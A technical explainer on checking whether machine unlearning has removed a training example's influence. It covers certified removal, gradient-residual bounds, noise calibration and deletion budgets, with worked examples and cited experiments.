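# How to check whether machine unlearning has removed a data point's influence

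## What it means to remove a data point from a trained model

Machine unlearning means updating a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the demand since then has come from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", lets people require companies to delete their personal data, with some exceptions. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe that machine-learning researchers often assume this right extends to models trained on the data, though the legal question is still under debate. They add that requiring a company to scrap a whole model at one person's request would be an extreme reading of the article, since the model was also trained on the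 data of thousands of other people. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one person's data without scrapping the model.

The word "unlearning" has since spread to other aims, such as removing dangerous knowledge or an artist's style from a model. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose calling the removal of particular training examples "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. A person who requests deletion of their data is asking for untraining in this sense, but nearly all the technical literature on it uses the term "unlearning".

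### How training leaves a trace

A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters or weights. A loss function scores how far the model's output for an example lies from the desired output, and training searches for parameters that make the total loss over the training data small. The search runs on gradients. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the other way. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, each step works on a small batch of examples:

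new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient over the batch),

where η sets the length of the step.

Training averages each example's gradient with the others in its batch, and the next step starts from the updated parameters. Each example therefore also affects the gradients that all the other examples produce later. No parameter or group of parameters holds the record by itself. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with blocks from many friends, each of whom supplies a block every few centimetres. When one friend asks for the blocks back, the straightforward way to return them is to take the castle apart. Erasing a record from the company's database does not change the trained model.

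Training data can leave a strong trace in a model. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) looked for 200 books in 14 open-weight models and found that one model, Llama 3.1 70B, reproduces *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost verbatim from its first few words. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, and a single example usually leaves a much fainter trace, which takes a statistical test to detect. Triantafillou and colleagues measure the strength of the trace with a score due to Vitaly Feldman: the probability that a model trained with the example predicts its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. A picture of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would output "chair" for that cat unless it had been trained on the picture. A typical, correctly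 labelled picture of a cat scores near zero.

### The retrained model as the standard

The deleted point is the training example whose influence the operator has to remove. If there are several, they form the forget set. The retained data are the remaining training examples. The retrained model is the result of running the same training procedure from scratch on only the retained data. It is the usual standard of comparison because the deleted point had no influence on it.

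A perfectly unlearned model may still classify the deleted example correctly. If the retained data contain many similar examples, the retrained model also gets it right, and removal takes away only the extra knowledge gained from training on that one example. A wrong answer on the deleted point therefore doesn't show that unlearning succeeded, and may mean that it damaged the model. Bogen and colleagues put quotation marks around the phrase "gold standard" for a related reason. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still generate something that looks like Spiderman. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a small but growing body of work in which researchers question whether resemblance to a retrained model should be the goal at all. Still, it is hard to name a better reference than the retrained model for a person who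 wants one record to have no influence.

Retraining is also random. A different seed changes the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so the final weights differ slightly each time. "The retrained model" is therefore shorthand for a probability distribution over models.

Exact unlearning reproduces that distribution. Retraining without the data point does so trivially. A nearest-neighbour classifier answers by looking up the most similar stored example, so deleting the data point from storage is enough. For larger models, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a scheme called SISA in their survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting*. The operator splits the training data into separate shards, trains a sub-model on each and combines the sub-models, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. However, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*,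 judge exact methods largely impractical at scale because they either work only for simple models or sacrifice some performance to make deletion more efficient.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters and aims to bring them close to those of the retrained model. Some methods are heuristics without any guarantee, such as gradient ascent on the forget set, which raises the loss on those examples. Others come with a proof, which usually relies on the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature by recording how the gradient changes as the parameters move. A Newton update uses the gradient and the inverse of the Hessian to move the parameters in one step to where the gradient would be zero if the loss were exactly quadratic. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) timed one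 such update at 0.04 seconds for a classifier of handwritten digits that took 15.6 seconds to train, and at 0.27 seconds for the last layer of a house-number classifier that took more than an hour and a half to retrain in full.

A loss is strongly convex with constant μ if its curvature is at least μ everywhere and in every direction. Equivalently, every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ (Davenport and Romberg, 2026, *Convergence of gradient descent*). Such a loss has a single minimum. Adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to a convex loss makes it strongly convex, according to *Strong Convexity*, a set of lecture slides for the university course CPSC 406. Strong convexity matters because it guarantees that the distance to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by μ. Without it, the gradient can be close to zero even when the minimum is far away. Neural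 network losses generally aren't strongly convex, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of certified unlearning methods that don't require convexity.

### A nearby model can still give the deleted point away

Guo and colleagues give a small example of why an approximate update is not enough even if it lands very near the retrained model. Take linear regression, which predicts by multiplying each number in the input by a weight and adding up the results. The first training input is (1, 0, 0, …) with target 1, the second is (0, 1, 0, …) with target 2, the third is (0, 0, 1, 0, …) with target 3, and so on. With these inputs, called the standard basis vectors, each weight affects the prediction for only one example. If the example with target 3 is in the training data, training pushes its weight away from zero and towards 3. Without that example, the weight stays at zero if it started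 there, and otherwise a penalty on large weights brings it to zero.

Suppose an approximate update deletes that example by shrinking its weight to 0.001, and all the other weights match those of the retrained model. The two models are 0.001 apart, and their predictions hardly differ. But anyone who can read the weights and knows what form the data take can tell that the example was in the training set, because without it the weight would be exactly zero. This would still be true if the weight were a thousand times smaller. A full Newton update avoids the problem in least-squares regression, because the loss is exactly quadratic and the update produces the retrained weights. With logistic regression and most other losses, it leaves a nonzero weight.

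Random noise can make the two models hard to tell apart. Suppose the operator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight, however the model was produced. The observer then has to decide whether a noisy number came from a distribution centred on 0.001 or one centred on 0. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible rule is right 50.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, it is right almost always. The noiseless models are 0.001 apart in both cases, so that distance alone cannot determine whether the deleted point's influence is still detectable. A definition of removal therefore has to compare the two distributions of models.

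### Certified removal

The definition that Guo and colleagues proposed makes this comparison. Write A for the randomised training algorithm, D for the training set, x for the deleted point and D∖x for the retained data. The removal procedure M receives the trained model A(D), the training set and x, and returns an updated model. M performs (ε, δ)-certified removal for A if, for every training set D, every point x in it and every set T of possible models,

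P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) + δ, and

P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) + δ.

T can be any set of models an observer might test for, such as those whose third weight is above 0.0005. For every such set, the probability that the updated model falls in T is at most e^ε times the probability that the retrained model does, plus δ, and the same holds with the two models exchanged. When ε = δ = 0, the two distributions are identical and the definition reduces to exact unlearning, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes. Without noise, the regression example fails the definition for any δ below 1, because the third weight is nonzero with probability 1 in the updated model and probability 0 in the retrained one.

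Guo and colleagues borrowed the form of their definition from differential privacy, which applies the same pair of inequalities to the training algorithm itself, run on any two datasets that differ in one example. A differentially private training algorithm therefore satisfies certified removal even if the procedure M does nothing, but training this way reduces accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, a fully private network reached 22.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for a combination of privately trained features and a final layer with its own removal procedure.

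Guo and colleagues describe δ as a cap on the probability that the e^ε bound fails. This works as a rough reading, but *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that people often misinterpret the parameter. Strictly, δ is an additive allowance, so an outcome that never occurs with the retrained model may occur with the updated one with probability up to δ.

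In two of their experiments Guo and colleagues set ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. Since e is about 2.72, a property that 10% of retrained models have may turn up in as many as 27.2% of updated models, or in as few as 3.7%. A property that no retrained model has may turn up in one updated model in ten thousand. The same figures limit any test that tries to tell the two apart. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, showed that the inequalities of differential privacy are equivalent to a trade-off between a test's two error rates,

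false alarms + e^ε × misses ≥ 1 − δ,

together with the same condition with the two errors exchanged. The algebra carries over to removal. An observer who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models as updated ones can correctly flag at most 13.6% of the updated ones. If the two error rates are equal, the observer is right at most 73% of the time. That is well above a coin toss, so ε = 1 is a moderate promise. It is also a ceiling for the best conceivable test in the worst case, and a real attacker may do far worse.

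### Three questions about an update

Removing a data point can mean that the updated model is close to one retrained without the data point, that an observer can't tell the two models apart, or that the operator ran the unlearning procedure. Evidence for one of these may be worthless for another. An operator can honestly run gradient ascent on the forget set and still end up with a model far from the retrained one. If an operator trained with differential privacy and ignores the deletion request, an observer can tell the model from the retrained one only to the extent that ε and δ allow.

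An unlearned model can be near a retrained one in its parameters or in its behaviour on chosen inputs, a distinction Xue and colleagues make. Gradient residuals and comparisons with a retrained model provide evidence about how near the two models are.

Whether an observer can tell the models apart depends on noise and on what the observer can see. Someone who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion can compare it with the updated one. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, object to the retraining standard for this reason, because it constrains each output but not what a series of releases reveals. Experiments can refute a claimed value of ε but can't confirm it. The audit that Sarmasarkar and colleagues built, for example, yields a lower bound on ε, and a low result may just mean that the test was weak.

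The operator's conduct is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because most machine-learning services run on the provider's own servers. Thudi and colleagues argue that even full access to the parameters would not be enough to check it. A gradient step depends on the batch only through its average gradient, and a different batch can have almost the same average. An operator can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains the deleted point with one that omits it but gives nearly the same step, then present the original model as if it had been trained only on the retained data. Thudi and colleagues call this forging and have done it on standard models and datasets. They conclude that an auditor can check only whether the operator ran a particular algorithm. However, forging is impossible when the retained data contain no suitable substitutes, as in the basis-vector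 regression, where no retained example can move the deleted example's weight away from zero.

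## What the gradient residual proves after one deletion

An operator can calculate an upper bound on the distance between the updated model and the retrained one without retraining. This takes one pass over the retained data to compute the gradient of the training loss at the updated parameters. Let L be the total loss on the retained data, including any penalty on the weights, and let u be the updated parameters and w_R the retrained ones. The gradient residual is g(u) = ∇L(u), and its length ‖g(u)‖ is the residual norm. If the loss is strongly convex and training always reaches the exact minimum, w_R is the only possible result of retraining, and the residual is zero only at w_R.

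### From a residual to a distance

If the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, then for any two parameter settings u and v,

(∇L(u) − ∇L(v)) · (u − v) ≥ μ‖u − v‖².

In words, the slope along the line from v to u rises by at least μ for every unit of distance. Now let v be w_R, where the gradient is zero. The left side becomes g(u) · (u − w_R), and a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so ‖g(u)‖ · ‖u − w_R‖ ≥ μ‖u − w_R‖². Dividing by the distance gives the residual inequality:

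‖u − w_R‖ ≤ ‖g(u)‖ / μ.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this standard fact in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* to check a finished model before its release. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses the inequality as a stopping rule, since reducing the residual norm below μτ is enough to bring the model within a distance τ of the retrained one.

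The derivation does not depend on how the operator arrived at u, so the inequality also covers the original model before any update. Suppose training reached the exact minimum w* on the full data. The gradients of all the examples then sum to zero at w*, so the gradients of the retained examples sum to minus the gradient of the deleted point. That sum is the residual, and it is small for an example that the model fits well and large for an outlier.

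A model with one parameter illustrates all of this. The model predicts the same number w for everything, the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss is half the squared error, summed over the examples. An example with value y contributes w − y to the gradient and 1 to the curvature. The total gradient is 4w − 16, so training gives w = 4, the mean. Deleting 10 leaves a gradient of 3w − 6 on the retained data. At w = 4 this equals 6, the negative of the deleted point's gradient, 4 − 10 = −6. The curvature is now 3, so the Newton update subtracts 6/3 = 2 and arrives at w = 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3, where the residual is zero. If the operator stops at 2.1 instead, the residual is 0.3, and by the inequality the model is at most 0.3/3 = 0.1 from the retrained one.

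In this example 0.1 is also the true distance, because there is only one direction and one curvature. With many parameters, the inequality covers the worst case, in which the whole error lies in the direction of least curvature. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) fits a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared weights) that predicts depth from image features. The curvature of the loss was at least 3,840 in every direction and about 3.94 million in the most curved direction. A residual norm of 451.6, one of the values measured in the paper, could therefore mean a distance anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.12.

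The inequality can be much tighter than that. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the output of CEU, a published method for removing connections from graph data. The median error was 8.9% of the length of the retrained weights, and the median upper limit from the residual was 14.1%. Both are far above the 0.1% tolerance they had set.

For a linear classifier, a limit on the distance between the updated and retrained models' weights also limits which decisions can differ. The two models' scores for an input z differ by at most ‖z‖ times that distance. If the updated model's score is further from zero than this, the retrained model puts z in the same class.

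### The Newton update and its worst-case residual

Guo and colleagues worked out how large the residual can be after one Newton update of a linear model. They train by minimising

L(w; D) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖²,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is a convex loss on each prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows with n, so each example carries an equal share of it. At the trained weights w*, the deleted point (x, y) contributes Δ = λw* + ∇ℓ(w*·x, y) to the gradient, which is its share of the penalty plus its own loss gradient. The residual before the update is −Δ, and the Newton update is

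w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the Hessian of the retained loss at w*. This is the same move as in the one-parameter example, with the inverse matrix in place of division by 3. For a model with d weights, forming the Hessian takes on the order of d²n operations, most of which the operator can do before any request arrives. Inverting it takes on the order of d³.

If no input vector is longer than 1, the residual norm after this update is at most

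4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

Here C is an upper limit on the length of any single example's loss gradient, and n − 1 is the number of retained examples. The second derivative of ℓ changes by at most a constant γ times the change in the prediction.

A Newton step would land exactly on the minimum if the curvature stayed constant along the step, so the residual is the change in curvature multiplied by the step, (H̄ − H)H⁻¹Δ, where H̄ is the average Hessian between w* and w⁻. Each retained example can change the curvature by at most γ times the step length, so the residual norm is at most γ(n − 1) times the squared step length. The step length is at most ‖Δ‖ divided by λ(n − 1), the minimum curvature that the penalty guarantees. ‖Δ‖ is at most 2C because the loss gradient contributes at most C and so does the penalty share, since the gradients can balance at w* only if λ‖w*‖ is at most C. Substituting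 2C/(λ(n − 1)) for the step length gives the bound.

In least-squares regression the curvature is the same everywhere. That makes γ zero, and the residual is exactly zero for any data.

Logistic regression has γ = 1/4 and C = 1. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 retained examples, the bound on the residual norm is 1/(0.01 × 10,000) = 0.01. The strong convexity constant of the retained loss is at least λ(n − 1) = 1,000, so the updated weights lie within 0.01/1,000 = 0.00001 of the retrained ones. Without the update, the residual norm could be as large as 2, and the distance from the retrained weights as large as 0.002.

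The bound grows quickly as the penalty weakens, because it is inversely proportional to λ². For the same data and λ = 0.001, it is 100, fifty times the limit of 2 that holds if the operator does nothing. The bound also grows with the square of the number of points deleted in a single step, so it is about a hundred times larger for ten points than for one.

Guo and colleagues therefore give a second bound, which the operator computes from the actual data and the actual step:

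γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖,

where X is the matrix of retained inputs and ‖X‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. They compared the two on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 8s. The worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent one, and the true residual norm was far below both. The length of the step H⁻¹Δ also varied greatly from digit to digit. Oddly shaped 3s and 8s needed the longest steps and typical ones the shortest, so the outliers are the hardest to remove.

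### Hiding the direction of the residual

A residual norm of 0.01 means the model is close to the retrained one, but the residual's direction can still reveal the deleted point. Suppose the earlier basis-vector regression has a penalty on the weights, and the update leaves the third weight at 0.001 instead of zero. If all the other weights are right, the residual is zero in every coordinate except the third. Anyone who has the retained data can compute the residual and see which input the operator deleted.

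Guo and colleagues hide the direction with a technique from differential privacy. Before training, they draw a random vector b and add the term b·w to the loss, which tilts the loss without changing its curvature. At the retrained model, the ordinary gradient, computed without the extra term, equals −b, which is pure noise. At the updated model it equals r − b, where r is the residual that the update left behind. An observer who computes this gradient must decide whether the noise is centred on zero or on r. The weights give the observer no further information, because the gradient determines them completely.

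Suppose the operator knows that ‖r‖ is at most some number ε′. If shifting b by a distance of up to ε′ changes its probability density by at most a factor e^ε, then the densities of the updated and the retrained model differ by at most the same factor. Normally distributed noise meets this condition except for a small probability δ. Guo and colleagues draw each coordinate of b with standard deviation

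σ = cε′/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)),

and the Newton update then satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39. With the logistic-regression bound of 0.01 as ε′, the noise scale σ is about 0.044.

This noise shifts the trained weights less when the curvature is higher. In the logistic regression, where the curvature is at least 1,000, a σ of 0.044 typically shifts the weights by no more than about 0.00004 along any one direction. In the one-parameter example, the curvature is only 3. Hiding the residual of 0.3 there requires a σ of about 1.3, which scatters the trained value around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.44, more than four times the error the noise hides.

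The operator can also leave the loss alone and add publication noise, which is random noise on the parameters just before release. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) analyses a single Newton step followed by normally distributed publication noise. This noise has to mask the distance between the updated and retrained parameters, so the operator first divides the residual bound by μ to bound that distance. In the logistic regression the bound is 0.00001, and the same c gives noise of about 0.00004 per weight, similar to the shift that b causes. He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, build versions of their method with each kind of noise. The operator must include the random term in the loss from the start, before any deletion request, but can add publication noise at release. The guarantee for publication noise compares the updated model with a retrained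 model that has received noise of the same size.

### Conditions

The operator needs the retained data, or at least a way to compute their gradient accurately. Stored summaries of the data may not be accurate enough. A ridge regression can be solved from two such summaries, and each deletion subtracts the deleted point's share from them, with a small rounding error. Zhao and colleagues stress-tested 9,000 models produced by sequences of deletions, with the summaries stored at 32-bit precision. They found that 1,703 models were further from the retrained model than the tolerance allowed, but a check against the stored summaries passed all 1,703. Privacy rules can also prevent an operator from storing the original data indefinitely, as Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021). *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*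 (2025) addresses the case where the original data are unavailable, which the usual Newton bounds don't cover.

The loss must also be strongly convex, with a known constant μ. In the basis-vector regression without a penalty, the residual is zero whether the third weight is 0, 0.001 or 3. Adding a penalty gives a safe value of μ, which is λ(n − 1) in the notation of Guo and colleagues. An operator who guesses μ too high will report too small a distance. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex, so a small residual proves less for them.

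A residual norm can't be used to judge distance without μ, because the norm depends on how the loss is written. For example, He and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it. In the logistic regression, averaging changes the residual bound from 0.01 to 0.000001 and μ from 1,000 to 0.1, but the distance stays the same.

Unlike the residual inequality, the Newton bound also requires that the original training reached the exact minimum. Suppose training in the one-parameter example had stopped at 4.1. The deleted point's gradient there is −5.9, so the update of Guo and colleagues moves w to 4.1 − 5.9/3, or about 2.13. The residual is 0.4, the same as the gradient on the full data when training stopped, because the update removes only the deleted point's contribution. If the operator instead divides the whole gradient on the retained data, 6.3, by 3, the step ends at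 the correct value, 2.

Benarroch and colleagues measured this effect in their ridge regression, where the Newton update ought to be exact. The update left a residual norm of 451.6 after 1,000 training steps, about 1.1 after 5,000, and 0.47 from 10,000 steps on. With σ = 0.5, the formula of Guo and colleagues gives an ε of about 4,000 for the first residual, which guarantees nothing, and about 4.4 for the last. Adjusting the weights after training can cause a similar problem. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) notes that forcing a fitted model back within a size limit generally moves it off the minimum and invalidates the Newton analysis.

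Finally, the bound ε′ must not depend on the noise b, because the proof requires the limit on the residual to hold for every b that could have led to a given model. Measuring the residual after training gives its value for only one draw of b. Benarroch and colleagues used the measured value anyway because the bound they could prove in advance was extremely conservative, so their ε values for the Newton method are estimates. The difference is probably slight in their case, since the residual after 1,000 steps was 451.64 without b and 451.61 with it. Guo and colleagues themselves treat the residual as statistically independent of b in their proof, although b slightly affects it by shifting the trained weights. An operator can meet the condition as they state it by fixing ε′ and σ before training and retraining if the residual bound ever exceeds ε′.

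### Correcting features and labels

Sometimes a person wants only one detail removed. Warnecke and colleagues give the example of a celebrity's home address that appears in thousands of posts. Deleting all those posts would make the model lose far more than the address. Their method keeps the examples and corrects the details, so the unlearned model is compared with one trained from scratch on the corrected data, and the residual is the gradient of the loss on that data.

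Their second-order update is a Newton update for replacing examples with corrected ones. The operator sums the gradients of the corrected examples at the trained weights, subtracts the gradients of the originals, multiplies the difference by the inverse Hessian and subtracts the result from the weights. Suppose the 10 in the one-parameter example was a typing error for 2. The corrected example has gradient 4 − 2 = 2 and the original has −6, a difference of 8. There are still four examples, so the curvature is 4 and the update moves w from 4 to 2, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 2. A first-order update takes less computation because it multiplies the same difference by a small constant instead of the inverse Hessian.

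Warnecke and colleagues prove bounds on the gradient residual after first-order and second-order updates that account for changed features. If |Z| is the number of affected examples and M is the sum of the largest changes to each feature, the first-order bound is proportional to M|Z| and the second-order bound to M²|Z|². The noise is calibrated in the same way as for whole examples. To remove a feature entirely from a linear model, the operator sets it to zero in all the data, updates the weights and then drops the input.

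Warnecke and colleagues tested both updates on logistic regressions for spam, Android malware, income and diabetes. On three of the four datasets, the second-order update left residual norms about ten times smaller than those of the other methods, which included fine-tuning on the corrected data. The residuals grew with the number of changed features. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, accuracy after the second-order update stayed close to that of retraining for up to 60 changed features, while accuracy after most of the other methods dropped sharply at 20 or fewer. But they set the noise in this test from the residuals of 100 randomly chosen combinations of features. A different combination could leave a larger residual than any in the sample, and the stated ε and δ would not hold for it.

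## Adding up residuals over many deletions

Guo and colleagues' Newton update removes only the deleted point's contribution to the gradient. Any residual from earlier updates stays, as the 0.4 left by unfinished training did in the one-parameter example, and each deletion adds its own error. Guo and colleagues prove that if the residual norm is at most ε′ after one deletion, it is at most Tε′ after T deletions.

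### Why the worst case is linear

The proof is by induction. Suppose T deletions have led to weights w_T whose residual u_T has length at most Tε′. These weights minimise a tilted version of the loss L on the retained data, L(w) − u_T·w. The added term subtracts u_T from the gradient everywhere, which makes the gradient at w_T zero, and it leaves the Hessian unchanged because it is linear. The next deletion therefore starts from an exact minimum of the tilted loss, so the single-deletion argument applies and the update leaves a residual u′ of length at most ε′ on that loss. On the actual loss the residual is u_T + u′, which has length at most (T + 1)ε′ by the triangle inequality.

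The total reaches this limit only if all the errors point the same way. Two errors of length 0.01 at right angles add up to 0.014, and a hundred such errors in unrelated directions would add up to about 0.1 instead of 1.

The operator can also delete a batch of m points in one Newton step. In the worst case their contributions all point the same way, which makes the step m times as long. The bound is proportional to the square of the step length, so it grows as m²:

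4γm²C² / (λ²(n − m)).

In the earlier logistic regression, deleting ten points one at a time leaves a residual of at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, while deleting them in one batch can leave a residual of 1. Deleting them one at a time leaves a smaller residual because the operator recomputes the Hessian after each deletion, which takes ten times as many matrix inversions.

### The residual budget

The noise calibration σ = cε′/ε also works in reverse. Once the operator has chosen σ, the noise can hide any residual up to a length of σε/c, which is the residual budget. Guo and colleagues built their algorithm for repeated removal around it. The operator draws b, trains on the loss with the extra term b·w, and sets a running total β to zero. Each deletion request then goes through these steps:

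1. Add up the gradient contributions of the points to delete, at the current weights w and with their shares of the penalty. The sum is Δ.
2. Compute the Hessian H at w, leaving out all the points deleted so far and the new ones.
3. Remove the new points' rows from the input matrix X.
4. Add γ · ‖X‖ · ‖H⁻¹Δ‖ · ‖XH⁻¹Δ‖ to β. This is the data-dependent bound for the new step.
5. If β is now above σε/c, retrain from scratch on the retained data with a new b.
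6. Otherwise, replace w with w + H⁻¹Δ.

The algorithm as published does not reset β after retraining, even though a newly trained model has no residual. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) restates the algorithm with the reset.

ε and δ stay the same across all deletions because the algorithm compares the total accumulated residual with the noise, and a single b has to mask that total. The method in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* instead computes each Newton step from the full gradient on the retained data, which also corrects error carried over from earlier steps, and draws fresh noise for every release.

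With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.39 and the budget is about 2.28. If each deletion adds the worst-case bound of 0.01, the budget lasts for about 228 deletions. The exact number is 225, because the bound is inversely proportional to the number of retained examples and so rises slightly with each deletion. After 225 deletions, the weights are still within about 0.0023 of the retrained weights. For deletions in batches of ten, the worst-case bound allows only two batches, or 20 points. With no update, one deletion could leave a residual of 2 and use up nearly the whole budget.

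With λ = 0.01 instead of 0.1, the worst-case bound rises to 1 per deletion, and the same budget covers only two deletions.

### How many deletions a model can support

Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on their classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, deleting points one at a time and in batches of ten. The sum of the data-dependent bounds grew roughly linearly in both cases. As deletions accumulated, the worst-case bound stayed far above the data-dependent bound, which stayed far above the true residual. The data-dependent bound therefore allows several orders of magnitude more deletions on the same budget than the worst-case bound does. A tighter analysis could allow many more, but without one, the operator has to retrain long before the true residual becomes too large for the noise to hide.

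The number of deletions the budget allows also depends on which points people ask to delete. The step H⁻¹Δ appears twice in the data-dependent bound, so a step ten times as long uses a hundred times as much of the budget, and the oddly shaped digits use the most. When Benarroch and colleagues retrained an image classifier eight times, leaving out a different training example each time, the distance the weights moved varied by a factor of 2,000. Marchant and colleagues showed that adversarial training data can exhaust the budget early.

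Marchant and colleagues also counted how many ordinary deletions a 3-versus-8 classifier supports before it needs retraining. The table gives the average counts and the classifier's accuracy before any deletion.

| Penalty λ | Deletions, σ = 1 | Accuracy, σ = 1 | Deletions, σ = 10 | Accuracy, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3.6 | 96.2% | 0 | 91.9% |
| 0.0001 | 5.8 | 96.8% | 9.3 | 93.2% |
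| 0.001 | 16.4 | 95.8% | 132 | 95.4% |
| 0.01 | 188 | 92.6% | 1,640 | 92.6% |

A stronger penalty allows more deletions, and so does more noise unless the penalty is very weak. Both reduce accuracy from the start, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion.

Guo and colleagues found a similar trade-off on LSUN, a dataset of photographs of ten kinds of scene. They trained one linear classifier per kind of scene on a million of the photographs, using features from a network that others had trained on public images. An ordinary model reached 88.6% accuracy, while one with enough noise and penalty to support over 10,000 deletions at ε = 1 reached 83.3%.

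Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. For 10,000 deletions, the updates would take 80 minutes, and retraining after every request would take two weeks. But if the requests can wait, a single retraining run of about two minutes could delete all 10,000 points, so the updates save time only when requests must be handled separately.

The budget in the LSUN experiment covers only the linear classifiers, which is enough if nobody asks to delete the images used to train the feature extractor. If the extractor also learned from private data, Guo and colleagues train it with differential privacy and add its ε and δ to those of the linear layer. The deletion updates don't change the extractor, so its contribution to the total ε grows with every deletion. To support ten deletions in their house-number experiment, they trained the extractor at about a tenth of the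 total ε.

All these models have far fewer weights than training examples. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies models with about as many weights as examples, and with a penalty that does not grow with the dataset. The worst-case distance from the retrained model can then be unbounded, in which case no finite amount of noise works for every dataset. The paper instead gives a guarantee that holds for all but a small fraction of datasets. Even with this weaker guarantee, one Newton step leaves an error that shrinks only as 1/√n, and the noise needed to hide it spoils the predictions. A second Newton step makes the error small enough to hide without spoiling them.

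### Deletions from graphs

In a graph, deleting one record changes the inputs of others. *Certified Graph Unlearning* (Chien, Pan and Milenkovic, 2022) adapts the method to models that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The basic model runs K rounds of averaging each node's features with those of its neighbours, then feeds the result to a linear classifier. A deletion request may cover a node's features, an edge, or a whole node with its edges. In each case, Δ has to include the change in the gradients of all retained nodes whose averages have shifted.

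For removing one node's features and label, the residual norm after the Newton update is at most

γ(2Cλ + (Cγ₁ + λC₁)D)² / (λ⁴(n − 1)),

where n is the number of training nodes and D is the number of the node's neighbours plus one. C₁ limits the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and γ₁ limits how fast that slope changes. For logistic regression, C₁ = 1 and γ₁ = 1/4. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 retained training nodes, the bound is 2.25 for a node with seven neighbours, nearly the whole budget of 2.28 from the earlier example. With ten neighbours it is 4.1. Chien and colleagues also measured the data-dependent bound for every training node and found that it does rise with the number of neighbours.

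The number of averaging rounds K doesn't affect this bound, because averaging spreads a node's influence over more nodes without increasing the total by more than a factor of D. But the bounds for removing an edge or a whole node grow roughly as K², because these removals also change the averaging.

The same induction applies, so T requests leave a residual of at most Tε′. Chien and colleagues describe two ways to use this result. An operator who wants to avoid retraining can set the noise from the worst-case bound and the expected number of requests, but then has to refuse requests to delete highly connected nodes, which is awkward for a method meant to serve a right to deletion. The operator can instead keep a running total of data-dependent bounds and retrain when it exceeds the budget. On the citation network Cora, deleting 20% of the nodes this way was four times as fast as retraining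 after every request and reduced test accuracy by 0.1%.

### A running total that depends on the noise

The theorem behind the noise calibration requires the bound on the residual to be independent of b. The data-dependent bound uses the current weights, which depend on b because b was part of the training loss. The bound also uses the retained data, but this is harmless because a removal guarantee only has to compare models with the same retained data. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* relies on this to calibrate noise to those data.

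The table above suggests how strong this dependence can be. Raising σ from 1 to 10 makes the budget ten times larger. If the bounds didn't depend on the noise, the number of deletions should also rise about tenfold, and for λ = 0.01 it nearly does, from 188 to 1,640. For λ = 0.00001 it falls from 3.6 to zero, so the bound for a typical single deletion must have grown more than tenfold. With such a weak penalty, the noise probably pushes the weights to where the gradients are larger and the curvature is lower.

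Fixing the budget before drawing b meets the requirement as Guo and colleagues word it. However, their proof assumes that the residual itself is independent of b, and fixing the budget first does not satisfy that assumption.

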